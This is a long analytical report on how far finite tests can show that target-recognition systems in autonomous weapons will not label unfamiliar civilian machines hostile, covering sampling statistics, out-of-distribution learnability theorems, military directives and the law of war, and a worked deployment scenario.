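None of these tests used a broad set of farm machinery, equipment trucks or improvised structures. The closest object in the MSTAR tests is a single D7 bulldozer. Only four of the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR, the collection Shaya used, are special vehicles, and it has no home-made machines or buildings, although *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes it as "covering most categories of civilian vehicles". Armies and suppliers may have run broader tests and kept the results private.

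The table lists the main tests with published results, newest first.

| Test | Sensor | Known classes | Unfamiliar objects | Result | Hostile-label rate for civilian objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya, 2026 | Radar | 40 civilian types, ten of them missing at the test angle | None wholly unfamiliar | Up to 89.5% of images of the missing types assigned to other types | Not possible, since no class is hostile |
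| Flynn and colleagues, 2025 | Radar | Ten targets, plus three negative classes | Types and number not given | AUROC 0.95, overall accuracy 74–76% | Not reported |
| Cuellar and colleagues, 2025 | Thermal | Five to seven types | Four to six types, at most two civilian | AUROC 0.79–0.90 | Not reported, but the first two experiments could supply it |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | Radar | Seven types, including a bulldozer and a truck | Three military types | Accuracy 89% | Not possible, since no unfamiliar type is civilian |
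| Safaei and colleagues, 2022 | Visible and thermal | Five of eight types, drawn at random | The other three, at most two civilian | AUROC 0.88–0.99 | Not reported |
| Bapst and colleagues, 2017 | Overhead photographs | One military aircraft per recogniser | Two similar military aircraft, plus many others under one label | Most "other" aircraft separated well, close lookalikes poorly | Not reported, since civilian aircraft have no separate label |

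## What can a finite test say about an unbounded range of objects?

The published tests contain many images but few types of object that the system was not trained on. Cuellar and colleagues, for example, held out at most six types. A small sample can support a statement about a much larger population, but only if the evaluator draws it at random from that population and counts the right units. The most common mistake is to count every image as a new object.

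Suppose an evaluator draws 20 types at random from a list of a district's civilian objects and takes 50 images of each. The recogniser gives none of the 1,000 images a hostile label. If the images were independent, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the hostile-label rate is at most 0.3%. But a recogniser that doesn't label a harvester hostile in one image probably won't in the next, so most of the images add little evidence. If we count types instead, the evaluator can't rule out that nearly 14% of the types on the list would fail the same test.

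### Counting types instead of images

Both figures come from one formula. Say that a type fails if any of its 50 images gets a hostile label, and that a share p of the types on the list would fail. The chance that n randomly drawn types all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3%, and with n = 20 it is 13.9%. If 13.9% of the types would fail, an evaluator who drew 20 types would still have a 5% chance of seeing them all pass. For more than about 30 types, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the bound.

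Higdon reports that evaluators of target recognisers usually calculate confidence intervals from a binomial distribution, which treats every trial as independent. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is now the observed rate. In a typical collection the trials are images of one vehicle from many angles, so they aren't independent. The formula also fails when the system labels no objects hostile, because the observed rate is then zero and the interval has zero width, however few objects the evaluator tested.

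The next table shows how many randomly drawn types a test needs for a given upper bound.

| Upper bound on the share of types that would fail | No type fails | One type fails | Two types fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 types | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 types | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 types | 473 | 628 |

A 1% bound therefore requires testing 299 types without a failure. Collecting radar images of 40 civilian types for ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years. Those 40 aren't a random sample of a region's objects, but even if they were, a test with no failures would give a bound of 7.2%. Failures raise the bound quickly. In the worked test with the drilling rig, four of the 20 types got at least one hostile label, which gives an upper bound of 40%.

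Counting images is correct if each one comes from a separate, randomly chosen encounter. An evaluator who drew 1,000 encounters at random and took one image of each could fairly report the 0.3% bound. The bound would apply to encounters rather than to types of object, so the sample could easily miss a rare type on which the system always fails.

The bound also depends on how finely the list divides objects into types. If the evaluator tests three makes of each of the 20 machines and counts every make as a type, there are 60 types and the bound falls to 4.9%. That figure is misleading because the system is likely to give two makes of harvester the same label. It would be fair if the evaluator had drawn 60 makes at random from a list of makes.

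A type can also pass by luck. If the recogniser gives a hostile label to 1% of crane-truck images, there is a 60% chance that it will give none in a test of 50 independent images. The 13.9% bound applies to failures in a test of this size, and a longer test would find more.

### What are the extra images worth?

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information from similar observations with the design effect:

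design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per type, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results are within a type. It is 0 if two images of the same type are no more likely to get the same result than images of different types, and 1 if all images of a type get the same result. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would provide the same information.

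With 50 images per type and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. The table uses the effective sample size in the formula for the upper bound.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound on the hostile-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
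| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

Taking more images of the same 20 types hardly increases the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.5, going from 50 to 500 images per type raises it from 39 to 40.

A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every image of every type got the same result. The evaluator has to take ρ from earlier tests or assume a value. In the test with the drilling rig, ρ is about 0.69, so the 1,000 images provide as much information as about 29 independent images.

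Even with ρ known, the bound depends on the statistical model. The design effect corrects the variance, and it is only a rough guide when the test records no failures. If ρ is 0.5 and the hostile-label rates of the types follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between groups, the bound is 3.3% instead of 7.4%. An evaluator who can't justify both a value of ρ and a model should use the bound by type, which requires neither.

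### Several examples of each type

If a test includes only one harvester and the system labels it hostile, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause is a feature harvesters share or something specific to that machine, such as a missing panel. The evaluator therefore needs more than one physical example of at least some types.

If the test has T types, k objects of each type and m images of each object, the uncertainty in the average hostile-label rate has three parts:

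variance = σ²(type) ÷ T + σ²(object) ÷ (T × k) + σ²(image) ÷ (T × k × m)

The σ² terms are the variances between types, between objects of one type, and between images of one object. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 10, 5 and 20 percentage points. Four possible tests would then have these standard errors:

| Types | Objects per type | Images per object | Total images | Standard error |
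|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 3 | 50 | 3,000 | 2.4 points |
| 60 | 1 | 50 | 3,000 | 1.5 points |

If the evaluator can test 60 objects, 60 different types give a much better estimate than three examples each of 20 types. But with only one object per type, the evaluator can't separate the variance between types from the variance between examples of the same type. A reasonable compromise is to test as many types as possible and get second and third examples of a few, preferably types that are often modified or home-made.

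A random-effects model can estimate these variances from the results. In a simple version, the hostile-label rate p for one object is given by:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β + u(type) + v(object)

The constant β sets the rate for a typical object. The terms u and v are random adjustments for the object's type and for the individual object, and the model assumes each follows a bell curve centered on zero. Suppose β is −4, u has a standard deviation of 2, and objects of the same type don't differ. The typical type then has a hostile-label rate of 1.8%, but the average over all types is about 6.8%, because about one type in 44 has a rate above 50%.

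*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends statistical models of this family for tests of language models. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two language models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population. For a target recogniser, object types take the place of questions, so a buyer who wants to know about machines outside the test needs the wider interval, the one for accuracy across the population of object types.

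The summary also has an example of why the average isn't enough. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On one set, about tables of penguins, results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model repeated a question. On the other, about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. A recogniser with the first pattern would fail repeatedly on a few types of object, while one with the second would fail occasionally on many. Their hostile-label rates could be equal, but a list of dangerous types would help users of the first recogniser much more.

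These models need data on failures. If only one of 20 types fails, the estimated spread between types depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, and 20 types are too few to check whether the worst types follow that curve.

### What did the survey miss?

So far the evaluator has drawn types from a list. The list itself comes from registers, imagery and field surveys, and it will be incomplete. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a way to estimate what such a list leaves out at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate uses only the number of types that turned up exactly once:

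chance that the next object is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ objects seen

If surveyors record 2,000 objects in a region and 120 types appear only once, about 6% of further encounters will be with types that aren't in the survey.

This works because 120 of the 2,000 objects are the only ones of their type. If the objects came in random order, the last one had a 6% chance of being among those 120, and therefore of a new type, and the next one should have nearly the same chance of being of a new type.

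The estimate is fairly accurate for a survey of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at no more than 0.618 divided by the number of objects surveyed. For 2,000 objects, the typical error is therefore at most 1.8 percentage points.

Small surveys give less reliable estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model, which fall into six groups by meaning. Three groups contain a single answer, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, close to the specified true value of 21%. With only two such groups, the estimate would have been 13%. The paper proposes a correction that moves uncertain estimates towards 50%. With the published settings, it would raise the 6% from the larger survey to at most 6.4%.

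A low estimate can be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about how common the rare types are. If every type in a survey appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but the true chance that the next object is of an unseen type might be 0.1%. In that case, about ten of the 10,000 objects a weapon encounters would be of types missing from the survey.

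The 6% is a share of encounters and doesn't give the number of missing types. If each missing type makes up one encounter in 100,000, there are 6,000 of them. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a further survey would find. If it is t times as large as the first, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of types seen once, twice and three times, the prediction is:

new types ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

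If a survey finds 120 types once, 50 twice and 25 three times, a further survey half as large should find about 50 new types. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable when the further survey is larger than the first. If it is three times as large, the first three terms are 360, −450 and 675, so small errors in the counts can cause large errors in the estimate. A two-week survey is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many new types a weapon will encounter in a year.

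Object types missing from the survey can account for most of the overall hostile-label rate. Suppose the evaluator tests every type in the survey and finds a hostile-label rate of 1%, weighted by encounters. Suppose also that those types make up 94% of future encounters and the missing types make up the other 6%. If the recogniser never labels the missing types hostile, the overall rate is 0.9%. If it labels them hostile 40% of the time, the overall rate is 3.3%, and if it always does, the rate is 6.9%.

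The recogniser's results on the 120 types seen once are the best available evidence about the missing types, since those 120 are also rare. The evaluator should report their hostile-label rate separately. If none of the 120 is labelled hostile, the upper bound on the rate for similarly rare types is about 2.5%. This bound may be too low for the missing types, which are probably rarer still and may include more home-made objects.

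### When the population changes

The estimate assumes that the objects are independent draws from one unchanging population, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out. Surveyors can easily violate independence. If they stand beside one road for ten days, they count a home-made tractor that passes every day ten times. It no longer counts as a type seen once, so the survey looks more complete than it is. Naming mistakes can have the opposite effect, because a machine recorded once under each of two names adds two false types seen once.

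The estimate assumes that the population doesn't change, but war changes it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, points out that the estimate applies to whatever source produced the current batch. If the source changes, the old count of rare types gives no information about the new source.

Displacement brings in objects from elsewhere. Suppose that after fighting starts, a fifth of the objects in the open come from outside the surveyed population, and half of those are of types the survey missed. The share of encounters with missed types would rise from 6% to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14.8%. Nobody could calculate this from the peacetime survey, because it doesn't include the share of objects that come from outside or the share of those that are of missed types.

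Improvisation is harder to predict because people respond to the war itself. Drivers might weld metal screens over their cabs to protect against drones, and families might build shelters from shipping containers. Even a careful survey would miss these objects if they didn't exist when it was done. They may also become common quickly, for example if one workshop sells 200 screened trucks in a month.

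A new survey can update the estimate, but each one describes the population only on the days it took place. Fewer familiar types, or more new ones, would be a sign that the earlier test results no longer apply.

Every bound in this section applies only to the setting from which the test types were drawn. A test on types drawn from a farming district gives no bound for a port, where the weapon might meet container carriers and mobile cranes. The feature-selection experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a reject rule that works in one place may not work in another.

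### Can a recogniser learn to reject everything unfamiliar?

If a developer could prove that a recogniser rejects every kind of unfamiliar object, sampling would matter much less. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any training method could guarantee this.

Their definition of "learnable" starts with a set of situations, each with a population of familiar objects and a population of unfamiliar ones. A method is trained only on examples of the familiar objects. The problem is learnable if some method can, in every situation in the set, get as close as we like to the best rule available to it, given enough of these examples.

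Fang and colleagues proved that the problem isn't learnable if the set includes every possible situation. The difficulty comes from unfamiliar objects that produce the same measurements as familiar ones. The earlier toy recogniser, for example, measures only length and trains on tanks 6 to 8 metres long. It encounters 10 tanks and 90 unfamiliar objects, which are all 12-metre crane trucks in one situation and all harvesters with the same range of lengths as the tanks in the other.

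| Rule | Errors with crane trucks | Errors with harvesters |
|---|---|---|
| Accept objects 6 to 8 metres long | 0 | 90 |
| Reject everything | 10 | 10 |

The best rule is different in each situation, but the training data are the same, so the method has no basis for choosing the right rule, even with more pictures of tanks.

Fang and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of rule that neural networks can represent, it isn't enough either to assume that familiar and unfamiliar objects never produce the same measurements, when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Adding sensors to the toy recogniser until no harvester matched any tank exactly would therefore not be enough. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and the unfamiliar objects might lie in those gaps.

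A large enough network can in principle learn to classify digital images if the classes don't overlap, because there are only finitely many possible images. But the theorem doesn't show that a practical number of training images would be enough. A grey image of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^16,384 different forms, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold. Without limits on the unfamiliar data, no method is guaranteed to learn a nearly optimal ranking.

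Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and found more ways around it. They showed that assuming no overlap may not be enough, even with no limit on the rules a method may use. If a share α of the objects encountered in use is unfamiliar, every method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some situation without overlap. This minimum is 25% when there are equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar objects.

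They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that simple sets of rules would avoid the problem when one of the rules makes no errors. Each rule in their counterexample accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. These rules are very simple, but a method given no unfamiliar examples can't determine which number to leave out.

Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In uniform learning, one number of training examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every situation in the set. In non-uniform learning, the number needed depends on the situation and may have no upper limit across the set.

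| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| A gap of known size between familiar and unfamiliar data | Possible | Possible if the familiar data also lie within a region of known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two populations has no sudden jumps in density | Possible | Possible under the same extra condition |
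| No overlap, and the familiar data fill a region without holes or dents | Not always possible with two or more measurements | Not always possible with two or more measurements |
| The same, with the familiar data spread continuously | Possible | Not always possible |

As an example of the second row, suppose the developer knows that every unfamiliar object differs in length from every tank by more than 0.3 metres. The recogniser can accept any object whose length is within 0.3 metres of that of a tank in the training set, and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar object, and with enough training examples it will reject very few tanks.

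The number of examples needed can still be very large. Seven intervals of 0.3 metres cover the range from 6 to 8 metres. If a recogniser used ten measurements and needed seven intervals for each, the examples would have to cover 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million. Real tanks would occupy only some of these, but the guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

### What the theorems leave open

The negative theorems are worst-case results. They show that no training method can succeed in every situation in a large set, but not that a particular recogniser will fail in a particular district. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data and the usual tests have convenient properties. A recogniser might reject every civilian machine in one district even though nobody could have proved in advance that its training method would achieve this.

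The theorems also assume that the developer has no examples of unfamiliar objects. In practice, developers can train on negative classes, which gives the method some of this missing information.

Testing can still be useful despite these results, which concern what a method can learn from familiar objects alone. An evaluator who draws civilian objects from a real population and counts how many the recogniser labels hostile is measuring a finished system, and the bounds by type hold whether or not the training problem was learnable. But the theorems weigh against any claim that a developer's training method ensures that a recogniser will reject unfamiliar objects of every kind.

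The positive theorems are just as hard to apply to a product. A supplier might argue that its recogniser is safe because unfamiliar objects lie far from tanks in its feature space. A single harvester with the features of a tank would refute this claim, so checking it would mean measuring the features of every unfamiliar object, including those nobody has thought of. The supplier can test the claim on a sample, but it is then relying on the sample and not on the theorem.

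The theorems also treat every accepted unfamiliar object as an error, even a harvester labelled "car". Preventing hostile labels on civilian objects might therefore be easier than detecting everything unfamiliar, but these proofs don't show whether it is possible.

### Narrow the population or give up the rate

An evaluator can either narrow the population until a random sample can represent it, or look for the worst failures without claiming how often they would occur.

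| | Narrow the population | Report worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator does | Lists the civilian objects in one region and season, then tests a random sample | Tests the objects most likely to get a hostile label |
| What a failure shows | How common failures may be on the list | That this object can get a hostile label in these conditions |
| What a test without failures shows | An upper bound for the list | Only that this search found nothing |
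| Main weakness | Objects that aren't on the list | Dependence on the evaluator's skill and effort |

Narrowing the range of objects has a statistical advantage, because a short list is easier to test thoroughly. Suppose a district has 60 civilian types and the evaluator tests 30 of them, drawn at random, without a failure. At 95% confidence, the formula for an unlimited population gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of types that would fail. Accounting for the list's length lowers that bound to four of the 60 types, or 6.7%. If all 60 pass, the only remaining doubts concern other examples of those types and other conditions.

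However, an evaluator can also narrow the population to get a better result. Leaving out home-made machines because they are hard to obtain might turn a poor rate into an excellent one, even though people would still be driving them in the district. An evaluator who excludes objects should therefore estimate how often the weapon would encounter them. If they make up 10% of encounters and the system labels 1% of the rest as hostile, the overall hostile-label rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Excluding objects is safer when a limit on where and when the weapon operates keeps it away from them.

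Reporting worst cases avoids a false impression of precision. It also makes better use of a small budget, since testing one well-chosen excavator may reveal more than testing 20 randomly drawn vans. A single failure disproves a supplier's claim that the recogniser never labels civilian machines as hostile. But a buyer can't compare two recognisers by counting their known failures unless the evaluator searched equally hard for failures in both.

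Random sampling and a separate search for failures work best together, provided that the evaluator keeps their results apart. For example, an evaluator might report that none of 59 types drawn at random from a district's list got a hostile label, so at most 5% of the listed types would fail the same test. The evaluator might add that about 6% of encounters at the time of the survey were with types not on the list. A separate search of 200 objects might have found two failures, an excavator with its arm stretched forward and a truck with a raised mast. These failures would not change the 5% bound, but they would show that the recogniser can give civilian machines a hostile label, which the random sample had not revealed.

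## What can such a test justify in deciding where a weapon may be used?

Even after a careful test, someone must decide whether a weapon carrying the recogniser may search a particular area. Defence officials decide this in general before the weapon enters service, and a commander decides again before each use. Military rules require them to test the weapon realistically, and the law of war requires them to verify what they attack, but neither sets a maximum hostile-label rate.

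### What military rules require

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023). It requires "realistic" testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated and that its design minimises the probability and consequences of failure. The glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. It also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which would include firing on a harvester that the recogniser had labelled a missile launcher.

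The directive covers the harvester in general terms, but it doesn't mention objects absent from training or set a maximum error rate. A senior official must oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A test on cars and vans alone could satisfy this wording if officials accepted it as realistic.

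How strictly officials review a weapon depends on who picks the target. Most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. This includes a weapon sent to destroy any tank of a certain model, because choosing a model of tank doesn't count as choosing a specific target. If the recogniser only points out objects and an operator chooses each target, the weapon doesn't need the senior review but still needs testing. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

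These rules date from January 2023 and may no longer be current. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or sped up deployment. A Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would put design and safety requirements for such weapons into law.

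American guidance on test plans is a little more specific. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from DAU, the Pentagon's university for weapons buyers, recommends stressing a system to at least the limits of its mission profile and, for some systems, beyond normal limits. The mission profile describes how and where troops will use the weapon. If it lists roads, temperatures and enemy vehicles but no farm machinery, testers have little reason to include a harvester.

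Testers also need enough staff to look beyond the profile. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon's operational test office had lost many of its civilian posts, including staff who assess individual weapons. The GAO expects the office to have trouble overseeing tests effectively if the shortage continues. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers another GAO report, from October 2026, whose survey included target recognition projects. Officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines.

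Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles for military AI in 2022 and added JSP 936, a directive on applying them, in November 2024. The principle on reliability requires systems to perform within acceptable limits and to be tested regularly, particularly when used in a new context. Moving a recogniser from a desert to farmland would surely count as one. But the principle gives no figure for acceptable performance and doesn't mention unfamiliar objects.

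The United Nations talks have given testers even less to apply. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. A review conference in November 2026 was supposed to go further. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are unsettled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

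### Does a hostile label verify a target?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that defines civilian objects, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't a civilian object. Many states take "feasible" to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

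A hostile label can contribute to verification, but how much depends on the test results and on what is in the area. In the worked test with the drilling rig, the recogniser labelled the rig "missile launcher" in 45 of 50 images. Suppose an area contains one real launcher and five such rigs. Even if the recogniser always labels the real launcher correctly, 82% of its "missile launcher" labels will be wrong (4.5 out of 5.5 on average). A commander who has read the test results and knows about the rigs can hardly treat the label as verification, especially if a drone with a better camera could take a second look. Without the results, the commander might have no reason to doubt the label.

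Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. The treaty's examples are places of worship, homes and schools, but a harvester fits the description too. The rule works best when the attacker knows what the object is but not how it is being used. It gives less protection when everyone mistakes a harvester for a missile launcher, because nobody is in doubt. The harvester's protection then depends mainly on the attacker's duty to verify targets.

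The United States isn't a party to the treaty, and its *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. The July 2023 edition told commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This wording is better suited to cases of mistaken identity, because it applies before anyone has established what the object is.

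A recogniser's confidence score can't settle whether there is legal doubt. Even the harvester's score of 0.93 for "tank" was conditional on the object belonging to one of the known classes, and the attacker needs to find out whether it does.

A weapon should also hold its fire when the recogniser rejects an object as "unknown", because a rejection is no evidence that the object is military. An army might still be tempted to attack unknown objects in an area it believes civilians have left, on the theory that anything not recognised as a civilian or friendly vehicle must be hostile. In the worked test, the recogniser gave 60 of the 1,000 civilian images a hostile label and rejected 840. If the weapon also attacked rejected objects, the share of civilian images that could lead to an attack would rise from 6% to 90%.

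If the recogniser gives no confident label, the weapon or its operator can look again from another angle. The American directive already has a similar requirement. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its users intended, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A buyer could apply the same rule when there is no confident label. The military drawback is that the weapon would also hold its fire on some real targets. In the worked test, the recogniser rejected 100 of the 1,000 target images.

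### Realistic testing, limits on use, or comparison with people

People disagree about what a good test score justifies. The American directive reflects the view that realistic testing can support use, provided that the military tests the weapon for defined uses and tests it again when something changes. Supporters can point out that armies never test any weapon against everything it might hit, and that the directive requires sufficient confidence, not proof. This view is reasonable when the defined use is narrow enough for an evaluator to list what the weapon would encounter.

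But officials in the department that wants the weapon also decide what counts as "realistic" and "sufficient". Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly complains that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the organisation concludes that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Its evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons.

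The Red Cross thinks a test score alone can't justify using an autonomous weapon in an open environment, because the person who activates the weapon doesn't choose the specific object it strikes, or the exact time and place. Something in the surroundings triggers the strike. Even if the system labeled only 0.1% of civilian objects as hostile, the user wouldn't know in advance which ones.

In its 2021 position, the Red Cross calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants to require human supervision and restrict where armies can use these weapons, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects. Stop Killer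 Robots campaigns for a binding treaty, and Løvold quotes its director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

This argument is strongest where surveys miss many objects, since a test can't give an error rate for those. But the limits need testing too. Tanks are military by nature, but allowing a weapon to attack only tanks doesn't stop its recogniser from labelling an excavator a tank. Limiting use to places without civilian objects relies on surveys, which can miss things. In a small, well-surveyed area, supporters of testing and supporters of limits might approve much the same uses. They disagree about farmland and cities, where supporters of testing would allow a weapon if its results were good enough, while supporters of limits think no test result could justify using it.

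Others compare recognisers with people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, who can act out of fear or anger. On this view, a hostile-label rate of 6% is hard to judge without knowing how often people would make the same mistake. People do make it, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for an attacker.

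To make the comparison, evaluators have to test people on the same images, with a realistic time limit. In a 1998 experiment by See and colleagues, ten people searched simulated radar images for a missile launcher, which suggests that such testing is practical. Suppose 20 analysts label the 1,000 civilian images from the worked test, and they give a hostile label to 8% overall but to no more than 15% of the images of any one type.

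| | Recogniser | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile-label rate, all types | 6% | 8% |
| Hostile-label rate, worst type | 90% | 15% |
| Civilian objects checked per day | 10,000 | 500 |
| Civilian objects labelled hostile per day | 600 | 40 |

The recogniser has the lower average error rate, but the drilling crew would be much safer with the analysts. The recogniser also labels far more civilian objects hostile each day because it checks 20 times as many. A second analyst may catch the first one's mistake, but a second copy of the recogniser will give the same image the same wrong label.

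A fair comparison between a recogniser and people should also let the people do everything they can do before an attack, such as asking for a closer look or calling someone on the ground. Even then, the comparison would not measure errors like the one in Kabul, where analysts knew they were looking at a car but were wrong about what its driver was doing. If the recogniser made more errors than people under these conditions, that would be a good reason not to let it choose targets alone. Fewer errors would be an argument for using it as an aid, but the error rates of both might still be too high.

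### One recogniser in three places

Suppose an evaluator has tested a recogniser on the 60 most common types of civilian vehicle in a region, using 50 images of each, recorded on farmland in spring. The recogniser labelled none of the civilian vehicles as hostile, and it labelled 90% of real targets as hostile. The army wants to put it on a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area and dives onto a target, and to let the weapon attack without an operator approving each attack. It proposes using the weapon on a desert road, on farmland during the harvest, and in a city.

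The test supports the claim that the recogniser rarely labels those 60 types as hostile in conditions like those of the test. It doesn't support any bound on how often the recogniser labels other types as hostile, because the evaluator chose the most common types instead of drawing them at random. The types left out are rare, and many of them probably look unusual.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters in each place. The last two rows show what would happen if the recogniser labelled 1% or 10% of untested objects as hostile. Nobody knows the true rate, which may also differ between the three places.

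| In one search | Desert road | Harvest | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects in view | 50 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Share that are of untested types | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Untested objects | 1 | 80 | 1,500 |
| Wrong hostile labels at 1% | 0.01 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Wrong hostile labels at 10% | 0.1 | 8 | 150 |

The test covers nearly all the traffic on the desert road but not the background. A recogniser tested on green fields may respond differently to the same pickup on hot sand, so the evaluator first needs to record some of the 60 types and some targets in the desert.

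A local survey would then show which other types of vehicle to test. Suppose a drone watches the road for two weeks and records 700 vehicles. Fourteen of them belong to nine untested types, five of which appear only once. The evaluator tests all nine types, and the system labels none of them hostile. About 0.7% of future vehicles (5 out of 700) should then be of untested types, so the weapon would encounter about one such vehicle in every three searches, instead of one in every search. The army could reduce that number further by keeping the weapon away from the turning to an oilfield, where cranes and drilling rigs leave the road.

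Whether that is good enough depends on how often real targets appear. Suppose one target appears in every ten searches, so that the weapon correctly labels an average of 0.09 targets as hostile per search.

| Share of hostile labels that would be wrong | Before the survey | After the survey and extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| If 1% of untested objects get a hostile label | 10% | 4% |
| If 10% do | 53% | 28% |

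If the true rate is near 10%, a hostile label is weak verification even on the desert road. A separate search for failures on machines such as cranes and trucks with masts would give the army some idea of whether the rate could be that high. If the search found failures that could occur on this road, an operator should check every target. If it found none, the case for letting the weapon act alone on this road would be stronger but still unproven.

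The test leaves out the machines that matter most during the harvest. Limiting the weapon to night-time would help little, since farmers often harvest after dark when they expect rain, and their engines are hot. Waiting until winter would help much more. If only 150 civilian objects were in the open and 4% were untested, the weapon would meet six untested objects per search instead of 80. Testing the 25 most common farm machines might instead cut the untested share during the harvest from 20% to 6%, but the weapon would still meet 24 untested objects per search, many of them home-made. So the test could support using the recogniser to suggest objects to an operator, who would have to identify each one independently, but it couldn't support letting the weapon attack without an operator.

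Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack might remove some of the risk. Suppose the extra tests show that the recogniser labels some harvesters "missile launcher" because of their raised unloading pipes, but never "tank". The army could forbid the weapon to attack launchers. Engineers should do this by making the weapon ignore that label rather than by deleting the class from the recogniser, because without the class the recogniser might label the harvester "tank" instead. The limit would also prevent the army from using the weapon against real launchers, which may be why it wanted the weapon.

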